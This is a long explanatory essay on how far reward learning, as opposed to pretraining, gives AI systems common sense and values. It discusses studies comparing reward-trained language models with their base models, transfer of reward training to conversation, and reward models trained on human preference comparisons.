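People solved that smaller game in under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. At the same pace, twenty minutes of the hardest version is roughly 60,000 actions, still far below four million. The players had lost their visual cues, but they still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. They could also remember where they had died, and many said memorising the game was the only way to finish it.

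Prior knowledge can mislead people too. In another game, thirty people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### What babies know and how they find out

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke uses the term core knowledge for a small set of expectations that appear very early in life and support later learning. They include expectations about objects, agents and places, the three domains in Gunning's plan for a child-like machine. Drawing on Spelke's work, Dubey and colleagues report that babies as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole. Babies start grouping things by similarity at three to five months and become quick at recognising particular objects only at 18 to 24 months.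 This order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped people in the game.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, longstanding critics of pure learning approaches, argue in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that engineers should start by giving machines basic frameworks for time, space and causality, and have them learn the rest on top of those.

Knowledge that appears early isn't necessarily innate, because a two-month-old has already spent weeks watching things move. Some knowledge clearly comes later. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that most six-month-olds haven't learned that every unsupported object falls, while ten-month-olds have. Between those ages, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another onto the floor and watch each one fall.

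Nobody rewards the baby for this, and parents often try to stop it. A defender of reward learning could say that satisfying curiosity is itself a reward, as it was for the agent in the video game. That seems fair, but then the baby's having that reward needs an explanation. It presumably evolved, whereas the agent had it because a programmer built it in.

Rewards from outside also shape behaviour, but people don't learn from them by reinforcement alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that dopamine appears to signal something very like the temporal-difference error, so the brain seems to do some reinforcement learning. People combine this with other abilities. Someone sorting laundry can keep in mind that the baby's clothes go in the left-hand bin. A diner who knows that a restaurant has two chefs can tell from the soup which one is cooking, and skip the crème brûlée if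 that chef makes it badly.

The encyclopedia also warns that reinforcement learning models are flexible enough to fit behaviour that actually comes from working memory. Karpathy goes further and says people hardly use reinforcement learning for problem-solving, only for simpler motor skills such as throwing. The evidence doesn't settle whether this is true. The same models describe some quick rule learning well, but that learning may come from working memory.

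### Does common sense come before reward learning or out of it?

An agent without common sense has no reason to think that frying a potato with a fridge is sillier than frying it with a plate. Punishment can discourage both, but most people would need to learn at most that the plate is a bad choice. Yin, Weischedel and May (2020) use this example in *Learning to Generalize for Sequential Decision Making* to explain why reward-trained agents struggle with text games, in which a player reads descriptions and chooses written commands. They tested whether a language model's knowledge would help.

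A small network was first trained by reward for 10 million steps on 3,960 cooking games, where it learned to find ingredients, use the right tools and follow a recipe. On new cooking games it earned 70% of the available points. On treasure hunts, which it had never seen, it earned 33%, compared with 16% for random play.

Training a language model this way would have taken more than two years on the researchers' hardware, so they used the small network as a teacher. The network played the cooking games and recorded how highly it valued every available action. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then learned to reproduce those values. It scored 77% on new cooking games and 57% on treasure hunts, although it hadn't explored any games during training. One hunt had four kinds of key, each with its own locked container. The teacher kept locking and unlocking the same box, while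 BERT opened the containers in the right order.

An identical network with no pretraining scored 69% on the cooking games, so BERT's pretraining on text probably added about eight points there. The evidence from the treasure hunts is less clear. A small student network without a language model scored 46%, apparently because its predictions were uncertain and it tried more actions at random, which does no harm in a treasure hunt. BERT beat the teacher on the hunts in only one of the set-ups tried, in which it read the story and a possible action together and estimated the action's value. With nearly all of its parameters frozen, BERT scored only 26% on the cooking games, so knowledge from text wasn't enough by itself either.

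In this experiment, common sense looks more like a condition for learning well from reward than a product of it. Yin said in USC Viterbi's *Crafting Common Sense into AI Models Through Gameplay* (2021) that an agent with common sense "would save a lot of searching time". The teacher trained on reward for 10 million steps and still didn't learn how to approach a set of keys and locks. But longer or more varied reward training might have taught it, so the result shows that prior knowledge helps a great deal, not that it is indispensable. The result also poses a problem for Marcus and Davis, because BERT got its knowledge by predicting missing words, without anyone building it in by hand.

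### An agent can learn from more than its reward

The limit of one bit per attempt applies only to an agent that learns solely from the final verdict. The cleaning robot that found a locked door got a prediction error of −7.1 without any reward, because it could see that the door was locked. An agent with a world model can learn much more, since it can check its predictions against every camera image. The scarcity objection therefore fails as a general claim about agents that learn from reward.

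It also supports much of LeCun's argument, because most of the extra information comes from observations and the agent extracts it by prediction. The two sides are closer than the argument about cake suggests. LeCun's design for an intelligent machine has a world model, built-in costs that work like punishments, and a component that learns to predict future costs, which he describes as equivalent to a critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates value. The two sides mainly disagree about which kind of learning should contribute most.

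An agent that models the world mainly to earn one kind of reward may still learn a narrow model. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) imagine a Minecraft agent that perfects a wooden fortress for a forest and then ends up in a desert, where knowing about materials and building techniques would have served it better. They propose an internal reward for keeping a library of knowledge that the agent can recombine in many predictable ways. They offer illustrations but no experiment. Still, they identify a real gap, since a reward for the current task doesn't obviously favour knowledge that will be useful only in later tasks.

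### Can evolution count as earlier reward learning?

A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born. Karpathy uses this to show that animals don't start from nothing, since the foal has had no time to learn running by trial and error. A defender of reward learning can answer that evolution did the trial and error. Animals that ran badly left fewer offspring, so the foal's abilities come from a much longer process of learning by success and failure.

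Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a system to the point where reinforcement learning becomes useful. Patel objects that evolution must mostly provide a way of learning, because DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a human brain, whereas pretraining provides a great deal of knowledge directly. Karpathy accepts much of this but thinks pretraining also builds general abilities, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples.

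The appeal to evolution supports the broad claim that trial and error can eventually produce common sense. It offers little help to engineers building a kitchen robot, because they can't rerun evolution. It also uses "reward learning" loosely, since natural selection changes a population over generations, while a reinforcement learning agent changes its own policy in response to its own rewards. And anyone who relies on evolution to defend the claim accepts that each individual needs to start with a lot already in place.

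### Does watching other people count as experience?

Another reply is that children learn a great deal by watching others, which is also experience. In Silver and colleagues' formula, an agent's choice depends on its whole history of observations, including anything it has seen other people do. A robot that has watched a family wash up for a month can learn that plates break without breaking any itself.

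That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent must make every mistake itself. But the robot gets no reward for watching, so it has to learn by prediction or imitation. The reply also blurs the distinction that Silver and Sutton draw between experience and human data. If watching someone wash a plate counts as experience, it is hard to see why reading about it shouldn't. Pretraining on text would then also be learning from experience, which would leave much less to disagree about.

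### Learning that doesn't stop

However much an agent knows at the start, it will meet things it doesn't know. A robot that is an expert on crockery still needs to learn that one set of plates belonged to a grandmother and mustn't go in the dishwasher. That knowledge may go out of date next year if the family gives the plates away. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is always bigger than the agent, which in practice means that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs but can't eliminate it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he says all learning is continual and nobody used to need the adjective.

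Neural networks are bad at learning one task after another. A network stores old and new skills in the same parameters, so learning a new task can damage an old skill. Earlier training can also make a new task harder to learn. Ord recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari agent would use what it had learned from one game to help with others, but found that training on one usually impeded learning another.

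Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two categories of image apart, then two others, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. With this change, the network's accuracy on new pairs did not decline.

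The image experiment measured how well the network learned each new pair but didn't test whether it remembered the old ones. It therefore doesn't establish Sutton's current claim that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. Resetting little-used units could even erase a skill the agent rarely needs, such as dealing with a pan fire.

Language models can avoid part of the problem by using information in the text they are currently reading. Karpathy compares that text to working memory, and describes what a model's parameters retain from training as a "hazy recollection". A kitchen assistant can follow a note about the grandmother's plates without changing any parameters, so it doesn't risk overwriting what it has already learned. But the note has to be in the text it reads each time, and rereading it won't make the assistant any better at handling fragile plates.

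## What reward training adds to language models

An assistant that follows a note about the grandmother's plates learned to read in pretraining, before it received any reward. Reward training then makes the model far better at mathematics, programming and following requests. It might teach the model new abilities, or it might help the model use abilities it had already learned from text more reliably. To find out which, researchers give the trained model and its base model (the same model before reward training) many tries at each problem and compare the results.

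### Counting tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each try. Given 128 tries at each problem, it will solve about 92% of them (1 − 0.98¹²⁸). Now suppose reward training produces a model that is right 60% of the time on half the problems and never right on the rest. The trained model solves 30% of the problems on the first try, fifteen times as many as the base model, but it can't solve more than 50% however many tries it gets.

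| Tries | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 92% | 50% |

Almost anyone would rather use the trained model. Having 128 tries helps only if someone can recognise the right answer, and a robot that washes the plates one evening in fifty and throws them away on the others doesn't have useful common sense. But pass@k at a large k is still informative, because rewards can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives, just as Skinner could only reward a pigeon for something it did.

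### When base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about diagrams. For mathematics, they compared Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion against versions that had gone through reward training, mostly with a reward only for the correct final answer. The six mathematics tests ranged from school word problems to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students.

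The trained models did better when given one try at each problem, but as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. Some trained models were nearly 30% ahead with one try but still fell behind. Results were much the same for programming and for diagrams.

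On AIME, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to each successive token in the trained model's solutions. These tokens were about as probable as those in the base model's own most typical solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model, and that rewards only made it more frequent. The probability test used just two problems, though, so this conclusion depends mainly on the pass@k results.

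Training also seems to make models lose some solutions. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 tries kept falling. Each update makes the successful answers more likely and others less likely, including some rare solutions to hard problems. Making the trained model's answers as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

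The training fell far short of drawing out even what the base model could already do. Yue and colleagues compared six reward-learning algorithms, and after training with each one, the model's accuracy with one try was still more than 40 percentage points below the accuracy the base model could reach with 256 tries.

The paper contrasts this with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many tries the two were given, so imitation can add something new. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself had a lot of reward training, and the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller model's new abilities came from DeepSeek-R1's pretraining or from its reward training.

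Saying that an ability is "already there" also raises a problem. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically any text, so with enough tries it would eventually produce any proof, as would a random typist. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 128 or 1,024 tries is a practical number. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it makes the distinction between creating an ability and bringing it out a matter of degree. If reward training cuts the tries needed to reach an answer from a billion to two, it seems unreasonable to say that the model could already solve the problem.

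### Right answers from bad reasoning

Another weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reward training, and had a smaller AI model check each solution several times. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up with enough tries, but when the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them.

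Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Say that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with probability β. With GRPO, the method that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, the expected advantages in a large group are:

- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

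p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44. Sound attempts get an average advantage of about 1.46, and unsound ones about −0.36. So training favours sound reasoning even though the checker doesn't assess the reasoning.

This depends entirely on α being larger than β. The two are equal if every pencil question in the training set requires rounding up, because always rounding up then gives the right answer every time. Wen and colleagues saw something like this on easy training questions. After about 180 steps, the model answered most of them correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. Once all the answers in a group are right, the reward no longer pushes the model to correct the remaining flawed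 reasoning.

It's not obvious how to reconcile this with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who also worried about lucky guesses and checked some solutions by hand. On the hardest school problems that each model could solve, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. These samples are very small, but they don't suggest that the base model was mostly guessing. The programming results are stronger evidence for Yue and colleagues, because it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes all its tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. Wen and colleagues studied only mathematics, but they cite another team whose reward-trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 tries. That lead was particularly persistent on a newer version of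 one of the programming tests Yue and colleagues used.

The trained model didn't do better on every test under the stricter measure. On two easier mathematics tests, the base model soon solved most problems properly, which left little room for improvement. Reward training also brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training problems being all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes a lot of physics and answers in freer forms.

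### Problems a model always fails

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every try. In ordinary reward training, a model therefore learns least from the problems that would require something new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method designed to address this blind spot. A student model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then writes solutions to twenty problems, ten that the student solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond what it can solve. The student learns to imitate these solutions, then goes through ordinary reward training on problems from a selected range of difficulty. The cycle runs three times.

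Across five models, curriculum training raised the share of test problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 tries. Curriculum training made 226 of these solvable, but the total only fell to 350 because the models also failed 38 problems that they had previously been able to solve.

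Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. One of the five models was the small DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' reasoning. Before curriculum training, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one try and 16.7% within 256 tries, while 256 random guesses per problem would be expected to solve about 23%. Either it kept repeating the same wrong answers or many of its attempts ended without an answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to finish its answers, which is useful but isn't new reasoning.

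The gains also didn't come from reward alone, since the teacher's solutions supplied something the student hadn't found for itself. Still, twenty solutions a round is very little text, and the rewards built an impressive amount on them. Ordinary reward training didn't always narrow what a model could do. It raised one Qwen model's 256-try score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced. On AIME 2024, however, it lowered a Llama model's score from 53.3% to 36.7%.

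One study of models' internals gives some support to the view that rewards mostly rework what a model already has. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, a model relies on when it does mathematics. When a small Qwen model learned by imitating worked solutions, it began using many additional heads and kept using most of them. With GRPO, it began using relatively few and stopped using many of them as its reward rose and fell. Strengthening or weakening these heads often improved results on one test and worsened them on another. For example, halving the influence of one set cut the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3% but raised the score on an easier test from 56% to 63%.

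For the small and medium-sized models in these studies, ordinary reward training seems mainly to have made existing abilities reliable. It probably also improved the soundness of their mathematical reasoning. It is much harder to say whether the same holds for today's largest models, because outside researchers usually can't access their base versions.

### From checkable tasks to conversation

All of this concerns tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can check an everyday judgement such as whether to throw out a friend's chipped mug. If training on checkable tasks also improved such judgements, developers could easily give models common sense by rewarding correct answers in mathematics.

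Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far the gains spread. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both the training prompts and the kind of reward, so nobody could tell which one mattered. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied them separately, drawing 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, and ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model that scored the whole reply. Chat requests have no reference answer, so only the reward model could score those.

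The table gives results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The first two columns of scores show the percentage of correct answers, and the last two show the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a fixed opponent's.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
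| No reward training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. This suggests that the model already knew the mathematics and was learning to take more care, rather than learning new mathematics from its rewards. Better formatting can't account for all of the improvement, since only 1.8% of the base model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, while errors of reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Yin, Fu and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that the reward model may be able to reward correct reasoning even without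 a reference answer.

In the other direction, the gains were limited. Rewarding only correct mathematics raised the model's score from 4.3% to 29.9% on one conversation test and from 26.5% to 64.2% on the other, about 45% and 71% of what chat training achieved. Some of the improvement probably reflects how bad a base model is at conversation, since it has only learned to continue text and may not try to answer. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the remaining gap with chat training. General-Reasoner, trained from the same base on 46 times as many web questions with a checker, scored 30.3% and 65.0%.

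The prompts mattered as well as the reward. Replacing the checker with a reward model hardly improved conversation when the prompts were mathematics problems, because there are few ways to improve a correct solution. It helped much more when the prompts were web questions. Length and formatting can sway an AI judge, but chat training kept its advantage after a correction for both, scoring 77.0% against 62.8% for mathematics training with a checker.

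Another approach uses the model's own probabilities to reward answers that a simple checker can't mark. In *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons about a question, and the researchers then replace its answer with the reference answer and measure the probability the model assigns to each token. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the average without any reasoning. If the average is 0.3 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.5. An answer worded differently from the reference can still receive some reward, whereas a rule that requires an exact match would often mark it wrong.

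Researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 77,000 questions, none of them mathematics. Its average on four general tests rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. A version with a rule-based checker reached 54.7%. A model that other researchers had trained only on mathematics reached 52.6%, a gain more than two-thirds as large. The model trained without mathematics also improved on one mathematics test, from 63.0% to 78.0%. The gains therefore spread quite well between mathematics and other subjects, in both directions. But "general" here means academic questions with reference answers, such as graduate science and the application of theorems, and a question about the chipped mug has no reference answer.

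The benefits of reward training spread unevenly, even among academic subjects. In the experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues, training on mathematics with a checker left the score on a graduate science test unchanged at 43.4%, and training on web questions with a checker lowered it to 38.9%.

Neither team tested common sense. A direct test would ask a base model and its reward-trained versions the same everyday questions, with enough tries to tell whether a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge or a failure to use it. The conversation scores are a poor substitute because an AI judge may score a reply higher for being thorough or well organised, even if it gives senseless advice such as throwing away good plates.

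### Questions that are easy for people

Finished models, with both kinds of training behind them, are now extraordinarily strong in some areas. AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, introduced a test of 544 questions that are supposed to be easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. (Four.)

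The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues had each of 18 models answer every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure was how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each. The five best averaged 86% on this measure, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 scored 69% on a single try but only 19% on the stricter measure.

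Requiring sixteen correct answers is strict because small error rates add up quickly. With 97.8% accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶) if its mistakes had been spread at random. It did much better because it tends to get the same few questions wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

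A model that always misses one question in a family is hardly more likely to miss the others, so it usually doesn't lack the skill altogether. Yet models from different companies often miss the same version of a question. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one version of a spatial question, while the other three versions caused very little trouble. This suggests that something peculiar to that version causes the failures.

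About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects, such as overlapping keys on a ring, repeatedly caused trouble. *HumanSightBench*, another test from November 2026, also reports consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

In another 8% of wrong answers, which are more relevant to context, the model gave the standard answer to a famous riddle although the question had changed a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. It had the knowledge but missed what made the usual answer wrong, rather like the CoinRun agent running past the coin.

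Letting a model reason for longer helped a lot with text but very little with pictures. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of families passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Presumably, longer reasoning doesn't help much when a model has misread the picture. On the questions labelled as common sense and physical reasoning, longer reasoning raised the average across models by 13.8 percentage points. Only four of the 136 families have this label, so a few more questions could easily change the figure.

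Kelly and colleagues gave each original question to four people without calculators or other tools, and kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. On those questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. People made most of their mistakes on mathematical and logical tasks, which are easy for the models, and did best on the visual ones. They were not asked to answer sixteen times, so their consistency is unknown.

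The selection of questions also makes models look worse than they would in everyday use, because the test includes only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models got wrong. The results are good evidence that strong models still have strange blind spots, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user will run into one.

### Work that nobody can easily mark

The number of mugs is definite, so Humanity's First Exam is itself a checkable test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss a different weakness. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think there is "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified success and how well it does on open-ended ones. Their main example is AI research. Most tests of whether AI can do it consist of tasks with a clear measure of success,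 and AI systems have advanced rapidly on those tasks. But when the three researchers had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

One would expect this if models improve fastest where rewards are reliable and easy to obtain. Small-scale experiments by Yin, Fu and colleagues fit this too, since conversation lagged behind when only a checker gave the rewards. But they also found that a reward model closed much of the gap, so models may still be able to learn a task that no program can mark. Writing a research paper also differs from solving a mathematics problem in length and the amount of judgement needed, and a few rejected papers can't show which of these differences caused the trouble. Ordinary common sense falls somewhere in between, since most people can tell at once that binning the plates was a mistake, even though nobody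 could write down a complete rule for it.

### Dividing the credit

Developers train current models on both text and rewards, so any good sense a model shows can't be credited to reward alone. The same is true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to believe that a base model would have found it in any practical number of tries, or that an agent could have found it from rewards without first learning any mathematics from people.

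It may not make sense to ask how much of a model's common sense comes from pretraining and how much from reward training. Suppose a model answers 40% of everyday questions correctly after pretraining and 80% after reward training, while an agent with the same rewards and no pretraining answers none correctly. Rewards added 40 percentage points in the first case and nothing in the second, so their effect depends on pretraining. The 80% can't be split into a share for each stage, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a share for its width and a share for its height.

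Comparing a model before and after reward training is still useful, because it shows what rewards add to that model. But the comparison can mislead if the starting model has already learned from another model that was trained with rewards. In one of their programming comparisons, Yue and colleagues started from a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Anything DeepSeek-R1 had discovered through rewards would then count as something the "base" model already knew. Developers cause the same problem when they include AI-written text in pretraining.

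To separate the effects of pretraining and rewards, researchers would have to vary both. They could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with everything about fragile crockery removed, then reward both in the same simulated kitchen. Each model would need a control copy that got the same amount of practice but random rewards, in case practice alone made a difference. If both rewarded models learned to look after the plates equally well, and the control copies didn't, researchers could attribute that piece of common sense to the rewards.

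Removing all the relevant text would be nearly impossible, since a model could infer a lot about plates from stories about eggs and windows. Researchers could avoid this problem by filling the simulated kitchen with dishes made of an invented material, tough when cold and brittle when warm, that no pretraining text describes. If a model learned to let the dishes cool before stacking them after breaking some, it would have learned that rule from experience. It might still have needed text to learn so quickly. To find out, researchers could train a version without pretraining in the same kitchen and measure how much longer it takes to learn the rule.

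## Teaching behavioural values through reward

A robot that has learned to let brittle dishes cool before stacking them knows how to avoid breaking them, but whether it bothers depends on what it values. If it loses points for missing plates, it values plates only to the extent that they affect its score. People generally look after a friend's plates without being scored. They may have learned to do so from rewards, and if so, perhaps a machine could too.

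### Do people learn their values from reward?

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes that human values are concepts that carry good or bad feelings because the situations they describe led to reward or punishment in the past. These feelings serve as V(s), an agent's estimate of future reward. The fridge gained value for the robot because juice came after it. Honesty could likewise gain value for a child because honest behaviour tended to have good results, and the child may keep valuing honesty after the original rewards stop.

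If feelings store estimates of future reward, they should change with circumstances. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it before they find out that they now like it. Bad feelings should also spread backwards to whatever leads to a bad outcome, as in temporal-difference learning. Someone afraid of snakes may first refuse trips to the zoo, then become anxious whenever a friend might suggest one.

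These examples fit the account, but psychologists already knew about them, and Sotala concedes that the account is not specific enough to produce new predictions. The account also doesn't fully explain inner conflict. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five, even though they presumably wanted more treats.

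Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, makes a broader claim, that the mind constantly and automatically rates things as better or worse, and uses the ratings to select what to look at, remember and do. Haas draws predictions from this that some rival theories don't make:

- When researchers show a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternate. They should see a picture more if it has brought them a reward and less if it has brought a punishment, and they do.
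- People with psychopathic traits should make poor decisions about money as well as lacking empathy. Some studies have found this.
- Parkinson's disease damages the brain's reward system, so people who have it should have trouble remembering to carry out their plans. Most of the studies Haas cites agree.

Haas accepts that the claim would fail if researchers found a meaningful number of cases in which the mind selects without such ratings. This test is forgiving because nobody has said how many cases would be enough. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* suggests that if people judge justice by the same process that makes them value food, an agent that learns from reward might learn moral judgement too. But evidence that reward steers a person's gaze falls far short of showing that it taught them to be kind.

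Both accounts also rely on rewards that evolution supplied. Sotala describes simulated agents that could do nothing useful in the first half of their lives. The best reward function made them enjoy practising simple skills they would need later. A machine doesn't inherit rewards from evolution, so its designer has to choose what it finds rewarding, and a different choice could produce quite different values from the same upbringing.

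It isn't clear what counts as reward for a human being. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, considers two answers. If reward means inborn signals from things like food, sex and injury, then love and science are only ways of getting more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward means reaching acquired goals, such as raising happy children, we still have to explain how people acquire those goals, and learning them from reward would require an earlier goal.

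De Font-Reaulx suggests that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although nothing unpleasant has happened. This view suits machines fairly well, because a designer's rewards are also imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. Temporal-difference learning can still reach the right values from a noisy signal if the signal is right on average. But more experience won't help if the signal measures the wrong thing, such as sweetness when the goal is healthy eating.

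Other people's approval is another likely source of values. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and Haas linked morality to social reward. People pick up their litter partly because others think well of them for it, but someone who does it only for approval will stop when nobody is around. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose to examine an artificial agent's moral motivation by increasing what it must give up to act rightly, because morally motivated behaviour should persist as the sacrifice grows. An ordinary reward-trained agent will eventually stop acting rightly. If it loses 50 points for breaking a vase, it will walk around the vase only until the detour loses it more than 50. Most people would also break a vase to avoid a large enough loss, so it is more useful to measure how large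 that loss must be, and whether a smaller one is enough when the owner is away.

### Training on human judgements

Nobody can write down a reward value for everything in a house. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark about the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". People find it much easier to say which of two actions they prefer, so developers collect these comparisons and train a network to estimate reward values from them.

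Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a sink full of plates after a party. The chatbot writes two replies, one suggesting that they leave the plates to soak and the other that they throw them away. A person picks the first. Once developers have thousands of choices like this, they train a reward model, which reads a request and a reply and produces a score, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

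P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is called a logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

At first, the network might score soaking at 0 and throwing away at 1, which gives the person's choice, soaking, a probability of only 27%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise that probability, so soaking's score rises relative to that of throwing away. If three people in four prefer soaking, its score should settle about 1.1 above the other, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. Adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

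The developers then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores, using an algorithm such as GRPO. The reward model can score millions of replies, far more than the thousands that people might judge. The method works for conversation, where Yin, Fu and colleagues found that it did much better than training the chatbot with rewards for correct mathematics.

Reward models can also teach an agent to respond to context. Because the reward model scores the reply together with the request, it can give "throw them away" a low score when the request is about china and a high score when it is about paper plates. The comparisons don't have to cover every kind of plate, since developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, which has already learned what paper plates are.

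But a single score per reply hides disagreement. If half the judges prefer frank advice and half prefer tactful advice, the reward model learns a gap of 0 between the two, the same as if nobody cared. If 60% of people mildly prefer a joke and 40% find it deeply hurtful, the joke still scores about 0.4 higher, because each comparison records which reply a person chose but not how much it mattered to them. No set of scores can fit preferences that go round in a circle. If 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, each reply has to score about 1 point more than the next, so A would have to score about 3 points more than itself. The best the reward model can do is give all three the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

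### Writing the standards down

Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model judge replies against it. The instructions can be general principles, such as "respect other people's belongings", in which case the model picks the reply that better follows one of them. With a rubric, the model awards points for each item on a list, often written for a single request. Rubrics became a popular source of rewards in 2025 and 2026 for answers that no program can check.

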